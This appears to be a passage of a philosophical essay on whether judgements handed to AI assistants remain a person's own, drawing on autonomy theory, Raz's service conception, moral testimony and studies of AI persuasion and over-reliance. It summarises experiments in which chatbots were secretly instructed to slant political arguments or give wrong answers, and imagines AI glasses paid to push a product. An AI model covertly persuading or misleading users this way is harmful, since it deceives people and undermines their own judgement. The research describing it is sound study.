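Christman's test concerns the history of a desire. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes the conditions in full. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance must not be due to something that inhibits self-reflection. Her reflection must also be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. In his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman accepted that desires were too narrow a focus and hoped the model would also cover values, character traits and other psychological states.

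This test deals better than Frankfurt's with influences that a person doesn't know about. The diner whose AI glasses recommended a wine because its producer had paid them to may be happy to want that wine, in which case she passes Frankfurt's test. But she fails Christman's, because she would probably have resisted the recommendation if she had known about the payment.

Teresa might learn that the assistant had only the few facts she typed in, that it didn't know how often staff on that ward swap shifts informally, and that asking "should I report him?" had steered it away from suggesting she speak to him privately first. If she would then say "I'd never have decided it like that", Christman's test counts against the judgement being her own, even though nobody paid for the advice.

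In 2009, Christman changed the test to whether a person would feel *alienated* from a value after sustained critical reflection on how it arose. Being alienated from a value roughly means being unable to accept it as part of her own life story. This version covers basic values and commitments, so it fits Teresa's general view of what she owes her colleagues better than it fits one message. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects that Christman doesn't make clear how strong the alienation has to be. The test is too weak if only deep alienation counts, because a person could pass despite serious misgivings about a value. But if any alienation counts, hardly anyone would pass, because most people have mixed feelings about some of their values.

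Quante also points out that the reflection can be hypothetical, so that an onlooker works out what the person would think. This is risky in practice because an assessor who dislikes AI may assume that any user would be horrified to learn where an opinion came from. There is some evidence against that assumption. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points. Labelling a message as written by an AI or by a human expert made no difference, even though most people believed the label.

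However, a label only identifies the author. It doesn't explain why the author chose those arguments and left out others, which Christman's test requires the person to know. Most studies of AI persuasion don't help here because they measure how far attitudes move, not whether people think the attempt to move them was legitimate, as *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes.

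### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold instead that people govern themselves only if the process that produces their motives responds to a wide enough range of reasons for and against acting. We can test this by asking whether Teresa would withdraw her report if the rota turned out to contain a typing error. If nothing of that kind would make any difference to her, she isn't guiding her actions by reasons.

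AI assistants create a problem for this test. Suppose Teresa always does what the assistant recommends, and that it would have recommended something else if she had told it about the typing error. The process of asking the assistant and obeying it responds to reasons, perhaps better than Teresa does by herself, but she never weighs any of them. Fischer and Ravizza add a condition that helps somewhat. The person must make the process her own by taking responsibility for it, which includes accepting that others may fairly praise or blame her for the results. If the head of department asks Teresa why she accused the man and she answers that the assistant told her to, she hasn't accepted this. But she could also say "I chose to rely on it, and that's my fault." She would then be taking responsibility for relying on the assistant, but she would still have no view of her own about the overtime.

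A person's action can be her own even if she fails the test. The *Personal Autonomy* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. Even if he were too jealous to take in any evidence of her innocence, the killing would still be his own act. Similarly, if Teresa were so sure that her colleague is a cheat that no rota could persuade her otherwise, her judgement would be bad but still her own.

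Christman and Alfred Mele avoid this problem by requiring people to respond to their own reasoning rather than to the reasons there actually are. A person must be able to work out what follows from her beliefs and desires and change her motives accordingly, but her beliefs can be false. She also need not deliberate before every action. After years in payroll, Teresa may see at a glance that a claim is wrong, and that judgement is hers if she could question it when she had reason to.

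### Depending on other people

A person who consults others can be as autonomous as one who consults nobody, and these tests do not imply otherwise. People learn to reason in a language that others taught them, and they often find out what they think by talking to a friend. On *relational* accounts of autonomy, this dependence is normal. Other people can help someone develop the self-respect and self-trust she needs to have a point of view of her own, and they can also prevent her from developing them.

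So Teresa's asking for advice matters partly because it affects her confidence in her own judgement. A good manager might ask what she had noticed in the rota and what worried her about it, and she would leave the conversation better able to deal with the next case. If a year of asking the assistant has convinced her that she can't handle a disagreement at work without it, on a relational account that reliance has damaged her autonomy, even if every answer was right. But self-trust can be misplaced, and someone in her first week in payroll ought to doubt her own reading of an overtime claim.

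Some philosophers go further and require *substantive independence*, which means that people must form their plans free of others' control, even control they freely accepted. Critics object that someone who joins a strict religious order after years of thought would then not count as autonomous, and that the theory would favour some ways of life over others. Defenders answer that a purely procedural test would count people in badly oppressive situations as autonomous, as long as they had entered those situations in the right way.

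The same disagreement arises over the user who decided in advance to do whatever the assistant told her about difficulties at work. If she thought that decision over carefully, it may pass every procedural test, but it doesn't make her later judgement about a particular colleague her own.

### Three questions for an assessor

Because each of these tests can go wrong, an assessor should ask more than one question.

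*Can she give the reasons?* This is the easiest question to ask, and also the easiest to pass without having made a judgement, because Teresa can repeat the reasons in the assistant's reply. The assessor should ask for something that wasn't in the reply, such as which fact would make her withdraw the report, or whether she would do the same if the sum were £12. Someone who has weighed the reasons can usually say how much each one matters. A poor answer isn't conclusive, though, because an experienced person may judge well but explain badly.

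*Would she have accepted the opposite recommendation as readily?* The assistant could have told her, just as confidently and with equally sensible reasons, to speak to the man first instead of reporting him. If she would have done that without hesitation, her decision came from the assistant's recommendation rather than her own view. This question is the most revealing of the three because she can't answer it by repeating the assistant's reply.

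Asking whether Teresa would have accepted the opposite recommendation needs care, because that recommendation would have come with different reasons, and a person who weighs reasons should be open to good ones. If the decision was close, she might sensibly have gone either way. The assessor should therefore check whether she would have resisted at any point, for instance by noticing that the opposite recommendation ignored how large the claims were. A patient would also accept the opposite prescription from a trusted doctor, so a yes is evidence of deference but doesn't show that the deference was unwise. Teresa can also only guess what she would have done, so it is better to ask which way she leans before she sees the answer, or to show her two replies that disagree.

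*Would she approve of how she got there?* This is Christman's question, and the user can answer it properly only if she knows how she reached her conclusion. The assessor might go through the conversation with her and point out what information the assistant had, what assumptions its answers relied on and which options it never mentioned. She may be content with the process, or she may say that the conclusion was right but that she should have reached it differently. The second response is a reason to change how she uses the assistant, but not necessarily to withdraw the report.

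### Belief offloading

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, by Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, gives a more formal test, with three conditions, for whether an AI has taken over part of someone's believing. The first, dependence, is that the AI's output is a real cause of the person's belief and not merely where she looked it up. The second, commitment or action, is that she endorses the belief, reasons from it or acts on it. The third, sustained conformity, is that her later thinking and behaviour stay in line with what the AI originally told her.

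In one of the paper's examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks an AI which supermarket to use, and it suggests Waitrose, which has a reputation for being posh. He starts shopping there regularly and comes to see himself as the sort of person who shops at Waitrose. Months later a friend mentions that most of their group go to Aldi, which is cheaper and would have suited him better. In another, a user wants help wording a complaint to a romantic partner, and the AI also remarks that the partner was inconsiderate. The user starts an argument based on that remark and continues to interpret the relationship that way.

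These are recognisable cases, but the conditions also cover ordinary learning. A girl learns from her biology teacher that whales are mammals. She believes it because of what the teacher said, she uses it to work out that whales must breathe air, and forty years later she still believes it. All three conditions hold, and they would also hold if she had read it in a book. The paper's general definition doesn't exclude this, since it includes the use of "tools, agents, or institutions" to form, maintain or revise a belief.

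The paper tries to distinguish belief offloading from human testimony by arguing that an AI does more than pass on a belief someone already holds, because it generates or frames the belief in a way the user wouldn't have come up with independently. But good teachers do this too. A historian who explains the causes of a war selects the evidence, orders it and supplies a frame that the students wouldn't have found by themselves.

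The three conditions leave out why the person *still* holds the belief. A student who follows a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers owes the belief to her teacher, but if the teacher changed his mind tomorrow, she could show him why he was wrong. The paper comes close to this point elsewhere, when it contrasts delegating an inquiry ("research this; I'll decide") with accepting a claim mainly because an AI endorsed it, or keeping a belief because the AI continues to affirm it. That contrast would make a better test than the three conditions. For Teresa, the test would be whether she could say anything in reply if the assistant told her next week that it had been wrong about her colleague. Even this would not distinguish relying on AI from relying on other people, because most people couldn't defend what their doctor has told them either.

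Requiring sustained conformity also excludes some important cases. If Teresa sent the report on Friday and never thought about it again, she would have deferred to the assistant only once. This would not count as belief offloading under the third condition, even though a man could lose his job because of it. The paper is inconsistent on this point. It presents the conditions as jointly necessary but later allows that the first two may be enough and that the third marks the stage at which the belief becomes stable.

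### Whether an assistant can shape the approval

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt also describe how people offload beliefs indirectly. Someone may accept an AI's view of which news sources are reliable, and then believe what those sources report. People could adopt standards for judging their own thinking in the same way. If Teresa learned from the assistant that a conscientious employee reports every irregularity at once, she will approve when she looks back on Friday, because she is using the assistant's standard to assess its advice.

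Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue that users may absorb preferences and ways of reasoning from an AI into their picture of themselves. They also stress *source monitoring*, the ability to remember where an idea came from. Someone who has forgotten that a standard came from the assistant can't ask herself whether she approves of getting it that way. However, this is a position paper and doesn't measure how often this happens.

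There is better evidence on the simpler question of how far a hidden slant in an assistant moves people's opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of two versions for eight weeks. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone). It was to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when a related subject such as jobs or money came up. The other 1,738 used the chatbot without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of these to a single conversation, as part of the final survey, in which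 a chatbot argued openly against their view. About 81% of the 632 took that survey.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude towards the side argued | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of text about basic income | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |
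| Rise in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and 0.034 of one is tiny. The researchers could not distinguish the shift of 1 percentage point from zero. The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings. This rarity does not fully explain the small effect. The estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the others.

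These results are reassuring about a company that slips political opinions into unrelated conversations, but less so about Teresa, who raised the subject herself and asked for a verdict. An earlier test on the same platform is closer to her situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 standard deviations of that shift remained three weeks later.

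Open persuasion had by far the largest effect, and this kind of influence is not limited to one chatbot. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Yet a view someone adopts after an open argument is more plausibly her own than one that results from a hidden instruction, because she knew what the chatbot was doing and could have argued back. The size of an influence is therefore a poor guide to whether it undermines autonomy.

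People who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may still not weigh what it says. In the open conversations, people who had supported basic income moved against it by 0.42 standard deviations, and people who had opposed it moved towards it by 0.22. The chatbot could shift opinion in either direction, which the question about the opposite recommendation is meant to detect. This doesn't prove that people deferred to the chatbot, because both sides have good arguments and nobody heard both cases from it.

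The experiment also gives a hint about Christman's question. People with the covert chatbot trusted the service about as much as the others, but they were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Some of them seem to have disliked the process without knowing what it was. Velez and colleagues don't report asking them how they felt about their opinions after learning about the instruction. Participants had also agreed at the start that they might encounter persuasive material. The study also didn't measure whether the chatbot changed the standards by which people judge their own thinking. Such a change would probably take longer than eight weeks and involve more than one policy.

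Until someone measures it, an assessor can avoid relying on approval that the assistant may have supplied. Once Teresa has asked the assistant on Saturday whether she did the right thing, her satisfaction on Sunday is weak evidence that the judgement is her own. The assessor would do better to ask her on Friday evening, or to have her explain the decision to someone who knows the colleague and might disagree.

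## Deciding which judgements may be handed over

Even if Friday's judgement wasn't Teresa's own, she may have been right to let the AI assistant make it. People routinely let doctors, surveyors and accountants settle questions for them, and most would be worse off if they didn't. An assessor therefore needs a test of when it is proper to hand over a judgement. An influential test comes from political philosophy, where Joseph Raz used it to explain when people should obey an authority.

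### Raz's test

Raz set out his account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called it the service conception, because he thought that an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people who follow it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds three conditions in it:

- *Normal justification.* The person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by trying to follow the authority than by not trying.
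- *Independence.* On this matter, conforming to those reasons is more important than deciding for herself.
- *Dependence.* The authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to her.

Raz thinks a person can have a reason without knowing it. If Teresa will have to move in three years, the penalty for leaving early is a reason against the first mortgage, even if she has never read the clause that sets it. The test is whether following the adviser would help her act on her own reasons, including those she doesn't know about.

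Following an authority means more than taking its opinion into account. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* quotes Raz's claim that an authority's decision is "not just another reason to be added to the others". The decision replaces the reasons it depends on. This is very close to delegated judgement, and Raz thinks it can be entirely rational.

Himma objects that being smarter than someone doesn't give you a right to tell them what to do. This is a serious problem for a theory of government, but it matters less here because the assistant has no right to Teresa's obedience. She can ignore it, so she only has to work out whether following it would be sensible. Raz compares obeying an authority to taking advice or using a technical device. In each case, he says, people remain self-reliant because they use their own judgement to decide what to rely on.

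Raz modified parts of the account in a later article, *The Problem of Authority*. Kirby reports that Raz now said people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, through as much inquiry as the matter's importance warrants. Kirby argues that Raz's writings conflict over whether the follower must actually believe the authority is legitimate, and Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises the requirement that legitimacy be knowable. Someone choosing an adviser can hardly do without this requirement, though, because if she can't tell good advisers from bad ones, she can only pick a good one by luck.

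### The mortgage and the colleague

The test gives different answers for different parts of Teresa's two decisions.

| Judgement | Would she do better by following the assistant? | Is it more important that she decides? |
|---|---|---|
| What each mortgage costs over five years | Almost certainly | No |
| Whether interest rates will fall | Perhaps a little | No |
| What the freedom to move is worth | No, because it depends on plans she hasn't made | Yes |
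| Whether the overtime claims are false | Not from the facts she typed in | No |
| Whether to report him or speak to him first | She has no way of knowing | Partly |

The independence condition protects things like the freedom to move. Raz thinks that autonomous people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by taking on projects, commitments and relationships. If Teresa hasn't decided whether she wants to stay in the town, there isn't yet a correct answer for the assistant to find, though it can tell her what she would give up by leaving and ask about her plans.

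Under Raz's test, the colleague is not obviously an even clearer case for deciding alone just because the question is a moral one. If Teresa is wrong, most of the harm falls on a man who could lose his job, and her interest in making up her own mind is a poor reason to take that risk with him. The better objection to Friday's delegation is that the assistant was badly placed to judge. It couldn't take account of informal shift swaps that nobody had told it about, and Teresa had no evidence that its verdicts on colleagues were any good.

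Suppose the hospital employs an investigator who can see the swap records and hear the man's side. Teresa could hand the question to the investigator without settling it herself, and doing so would meet the test.

### The dispute over moral deference

Raz's test treats moral questions like any others, but many philosophers think it is odd to defer to someone else on a moral question. Sarah McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) turns this into a problem for people who believe in moral facts. If there are such facts, some people should be better than others at finding them. Deferring to those people should then seem no odder than deferring to a geographer, but it does.

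In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Without thinking about them further, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. According to Hills, Eleanor still lacks *moral understanding*, which includes the abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions for oneself. The friend's word can't give her these abilities, so if someone asked her about leather shoes, she would have to go back to her friend.

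Hills and McGrath both argue that deferring is also incompatible with morally worthy action. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* explains one version of this idea, from Kant, in which morality requires people to do their duty because it is their duty. A person who acts only because someone told her to doesn't meet that requirement. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, also discusses whether deferring damages a person's character.

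The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that relying on another person's word gives at best knowledge, not understanding. It argues that this makes such reliance less than ideal, but doesn't make it bad. Someone who ignored what a reliable friend had told her would not necessarily understand more.

Sliwa (2012) gives the fullest defence in *In defense of moral testimony*, pointing out that people routinely ask for moral advice and nobody minds. In one of her cases, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are richer than hers, for a larger contribution. They ask a friend whose judgement they trust. This seems sensible, because they would gain from a "yes" and so have reason to suspect their own thinking. A friend may also be better at seeing some things. Sliwa suggests that someone who grew up with many siblings may notice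 unfairness sooner than an only child, much as a doctor who has seen many X-rays can tell a shadow from a disease.

Sliwa explains the disturbing cases differently. When a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child, the trouble is that he needs to ask. Given that he does, he should still follow the friend's advice. Eleanor's mistake was to take one person's word on a controversial question. Thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, and she would have come to the opposite belief if she had asked someone on the other side. The owner of a painting that might be a Monet would make the same mistake if experts were divided and he believed the first one he met, even though his question isn't a moral one.

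Hills separates advice, which a person scrutinises and uses to guide her own reflection, from testimony, which she simply believes. On this view the couple are only taking advice. Sliwa answers that they asked their friend because they didn't trust their own reflection. If they think it over again, they may talk themselves into asking for the money.

Sliwa doesn't defend every kind of dependence. She describes Maria, who has no confidence in herself and leaves all her moral decisions to her husband, and calls the case very troubling. Sliwa thinks Maria is using her husband to decide for her, rather than relying on him for beliefs that would inform her own decisions. The distinction is a good one, but there is little difference between the two when the belief is "I ought to report him". Once Teresa has accepted that on the assistant's word, she has very little left to decide.

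The disagreement arises partly because Sliwa and Hills consider different lengths of time. Sliwa's example of the wedding couple shows that taking someone's word can be the best thing to do on a particular occasion. Hills is concerned with what a person can do afterwards, which depends on how often she defers and whether she learns from it. An assessor can accept both points. Teresa comes to little harm by taking one good answer on trust, but she could end up much like Maria if she does so every time.

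### When the adviser is an AI assistant

Some of Sliwa's reasons for asking a friend also apply to asking an assistant. An assistant won't have to pay for the wedding, so it has no financial stake in the answer. But it learns about the families only from the couple, and if they describe his parents as rich and rather mean, their bias affects its answer. A friend who has met the parents can correct for this.

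An assistant may also hide that a question is controversial. If a thousand people each ask a friend about eating meat, they will hear both views between them, and some will discuss what they heard. If they all ask the same assistant for a verdict and it gives one, they may all hear the same answer. By Sliwa's own argument, that answer would be a poor basis for belief, because the users can't tell whether the assistant is on the right side. Their agreement afterwards would add no evidence either.

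Two explanations of why moral deference seems wrong also have different implications for AI assistants. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that it seems suspicious because the adviser is usually a peer, someone no better placed to know than the person asking. If that is the whole explanation, the objection would not apply to an assistant that had proved much better than Teresa at moral questions. On Hills's account it would still apply, because Teresa still could not explain why the answer was right.

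It is hard to see how anyone could prove this. An assistant's arithmetic can be checked against a standard everyone accepts, but people who disagree about the colleague will also disagree about which assistant gave the better advice. Teresa might later find out whether the man had cheated, but she would not find out in the same way whether it had been decent to go over his head.

Hills's objection applies only when a person defers to an assistant. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferential testimony from a cooperative kind, which can give the hearer understanding. An assistant is well suited to cooperative testimony because it will keep answering "why?" for as long as Teresa wants to ask. She could finish the conversation able to say what would change if the sum were smaller or the man were ill. But the understanding she gains this way may be limited. Sliwa's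 later reply to Hills, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, stresses the importance of first-personal experience for moral understanding, and reading a good explanation of what it is like to be accused at work does not give the reader that experience.

### Whether following an assistant gives better answers

Whether Raz's first condition is met is partly a question of fact. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, because researchers can use cases whose diagnosis is already known.

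In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors (announced in Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). The agents question a simulated patient, order tests, and debate the diagnosis before settling on one. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Generalist doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches (박, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 2026). On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

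The gap is large, but hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, and the study didn't compare the system with them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. However, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports a similar result from an April study that included real emergency cases, conducted by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosing patients and deciding how to manage their care.

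So a patient with a puzzling illness who can see only a generalist may well get a more accurate diagnosis by following a system like these. Diagnostic accuracy doesn't settle whether she should accept a treatment that would prolong her life but stop her working.

A good result for one system is weak evidence about another. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses, instead of declining to answer, on questions it can't answer correctly. Its tests in autumn 2026 found large differences between leading models. These differences don't rank the models by accuracy, because a model that guesses a lot may also answer more questions correctly. But they matter a good deal for Raz's requirement that a follower be able to know whom to trust. If a model rarely guesses, the fact that it answered is decent evidence that it had some basis for the answer, whereas a model that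 guesses often may give the user a confident answer without any.

### Adding a person to the AI

The obvious compromise, in which the user takes the assistant's answer and then applies her own judgement to it, often fails to combine the strengths of both.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Margondai and colleagues report that people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

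Most of these experiments used simple classifiers that predate current assistants, and their results varied so widely that the averages are only a rough guide. But a trial with GPT-4 had a similar result. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave doctors diagnostic problems and scored their reasoning. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model scored 92% by itself, so the doctors who had it made almost no use of the better answers available to them.

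Later research on productivity is more mixed. Cui and colleagues (2025) found that AI help increased the number of tasks completed by 26% across 4,867 software developers, with the largest gains among junior staff. Becker and colleagues (2025) studied 16 very experienced developers working on code they knew deeply, a group the earlier pattern suggests should benefit. Being allowed to use AI tools made them 19% slower, but they believed it had made them 20% faster. The study tested early-2025 tools and measured speed rather than quality of judgement. Still, it suggests that people who decide how much to delegate by how well it seems to be going may be misled.

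### What it costs to keep one's own judgement

These results imply that a user who insists on judging for herself will be wrong more often than if she deferred to a more accurate assistant.

Suppose that Teresa would answer 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the assistant 90, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions, and the assistant will be right on 27 of those and Teresa on 7. If she always follows the assistant, she gets 90. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she gets 70, the same as if she had never asked. To do better than 90, she has to overrule it on more questions where she is right than where it is right. For that she needs to know something the assistant doesn't, such as how the ward arranges its shifts, and thinking harder about every question won't be enough.

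One reason for a person to judge for herself is that the answer may depend on what she wants. She then loses no accuracy by deciding herself, because the assistant has no more accurate answer to give. Margondai and colleagues distinguish setting preferences from verifying output, and suggest that only verification is clearly a skill that fades without practice. But people can be wrong about their own preferences. Someone about to buy a house in a quiet village might do well to listen if an assistant points out that she has been unhappy in three others.

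Even when one answer is better than another, a person may value having reached hers herself. Raz counts autonomy as part of a good life, but he treats it as one reason among others, which can outweigh it. Autonomy may justify an imperfect choice of career, but few people would think it justifies missing a cancer.

Accountability is a stronger reason when the decision affects someone else. The head of department will ask Teresa, not the assistant, why she accused the man. The man is entitled to an answer he can dispute, and "the assistant thought so" isn't one. Giving such an answer doesn't always require Teresa to have worked everything out herself. A doctor can justify a treatment by pointing to a laboratory result without being able to repeat the test, because the laboratory has a known error rate and somebody there will answer for mistakes. An assistant's opinion of a colleague has no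 known error rate, and nobody will answer for it if it is wrong.

The remaining reason to keep a judgement is that someone has to notice when the assistant fails. A person who has stopped judging mortgage offers won't see that a fee is missing from the comparison. But keeping a person involved doesn't ensure that anyone will notice. Green (2022) examined 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms, and concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight required. He warned that such rules can make a flawed system look legitimate and create a false sense of security. The need to catch errors is therefore a reason to keep a judgement only if the person can catch them, or is likely to learn how.

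People can also weigh only so much. If Teresa checks every sum in the mortgage comparison by hand, she has less time to think about whether she wants to live in the flat. And her own judgement isn't always worth protecting. If she has disliked her colleague for years, the assistant's suggestion that she look for an innocent explanation may be fairer to him than anything she would have thought of herself.

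The most important consideration is who a mistake would harm. Teresa may reasonably choose her savings account herself, earn slightly less interest, and learn how to compare accounts. A doctor who ignores a more accurate diagnosis to keep in practice puts the patient at risk. She could get the same practice by writing down her own diagnosis first and then treating the patient according to the better one.

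## Measuring how readily users follow wrong or arbitrary advice

Researchers test whether people weigh an AI assistant's advice or copy it by secretly controlling the assistant's accuracy and counting how often people go along with its mistakes. They look at mistakes because people who weigh correct advice usually end up agreeing with it, just as people who copy it do, but only those who weigh wrong advice have much chance of noticing the error. Where a question has no agreed answer, researchers can give different people opposite advice and see whether their opinions differ accordingly.

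### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who made 9,593 attempts at puzzles. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance. The puzzles came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

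Participants could consult ChatGPT on each of seven puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give and briefly explain either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle. The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no AI.

| | No AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles people got right | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
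| Puzzles on which they consulted the AI | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| How often they followed it after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

People noticed some of the errors, since they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. But when they asked the AI and it answered wrongly, they still followed it about four times in five. They were also more confident with the AI than without it (77.0 against 65.3 on a scale of 0 to 100), even though about half of its answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

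In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone could use the AI on all but one randomly chosen puzzle, and on that puzzle time pressure cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People under time pressure consulted the AI slightly less often than people with unlimited time and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%), although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. Those under time pressure who used the AI at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

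In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. Wrong advice still hurt the paid group's performance. They solved 64.2% of puzzles without the AI but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Because the money and the feedback always came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

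People were again more confident with the AI, and about equally confident whether it was right or wrong. They were still more often correct when they felt more confident.

People who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its errors. Across the three experiments, the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it were about 4.4 times as high for each standard deviation of extra trust. The odds were roughly halved for each standard deviation of need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thought, and fell even more with higher scores on a short reasoning test. These are associations, so they don't show that teaching people to trust AI less would have the same effect.

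### Offloading and "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave use these results to distinguish cognitive offloading from cognitive surrender. In their account, a person who offloads uses the AI's output as part of their own reasoning, while a person who surrenders stops reasoning.

On puzzles where people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2% of the time, which counted as surrender. In 19.7% of cases, they rejected the answer and solved the puzzle, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. Money and feedback reduced surrender to 57.9% and raised offloading to 37.1%, while time pressure cut offloading to 6.2%.

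The experiments recorded only people's answers, not the thinking that the labels describe. Someone would count as having surrendered even if they had read the AI's explanation carefully and found it convincing, or had already thought of the tempting answer before asking. The second case must have been fairly common, because people without the AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The 73.2% is therefore an upper limit on how often people gave up their own judgement when the AI was wrong.

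The comparison between groups is better evidence. Shaw and Nave randomly chose who had access to the AI, so the fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% can't be due to people who would have been wrong anyway. Some people must have given up a right answer, or stopped looking for one, because of what the AI told them.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

In a puzzle experiment everyone has to answer, but in life people can also decide that they don't know enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether having an AI available changes that decision. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The questions were obscure enough that the AI model, Step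 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time.

In some conditions, people earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for saying "I don't know". The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No money at stake: without AI, with AI | Money at stake: without AI, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36%, 6% | – |
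| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44%, 3% | – |
| 2: on request, with confidence ratings | 17%, 1% | 21%, 2% |
| 3: on request, with reminders of the stakes | 32%, 2% | 41%, 8% |
| 4: advice appeared automatically | 35%, 1% | 39%, 7% |

Without money at stake, people who had the AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people who didn't. Their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without it.

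Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what the person has reason to believe, and participants had no obvious way of knowing that the AI was so bad at these questions. When no money was at stake, they lost nothing by entering its answer. When they could win or lose 10 cents, answering was worthwhile if they thought the AI was more likely to be right than wrong, and most people's experience of AI would suggest that it was.

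The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse, because some people must have abandoned an answer they knew or could have reached. In the second experiment, people with money at stake consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. This also suggests that people had knowledge they weren't using. Their score was still well below the 33% that people without the AI achieved for the same money.

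It matters outside film trivia, too, when people stop answering "I don't know". When Teresa asked the assistant about her colleague on Friday, the best-supported answer was that she didn't yet know whether his claims were false, and she could have acted on that by checking for shift swaps. Once the assistant had given her a verdict, it was easy to forget that she could have left the question open.

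### Ways to measure reliance

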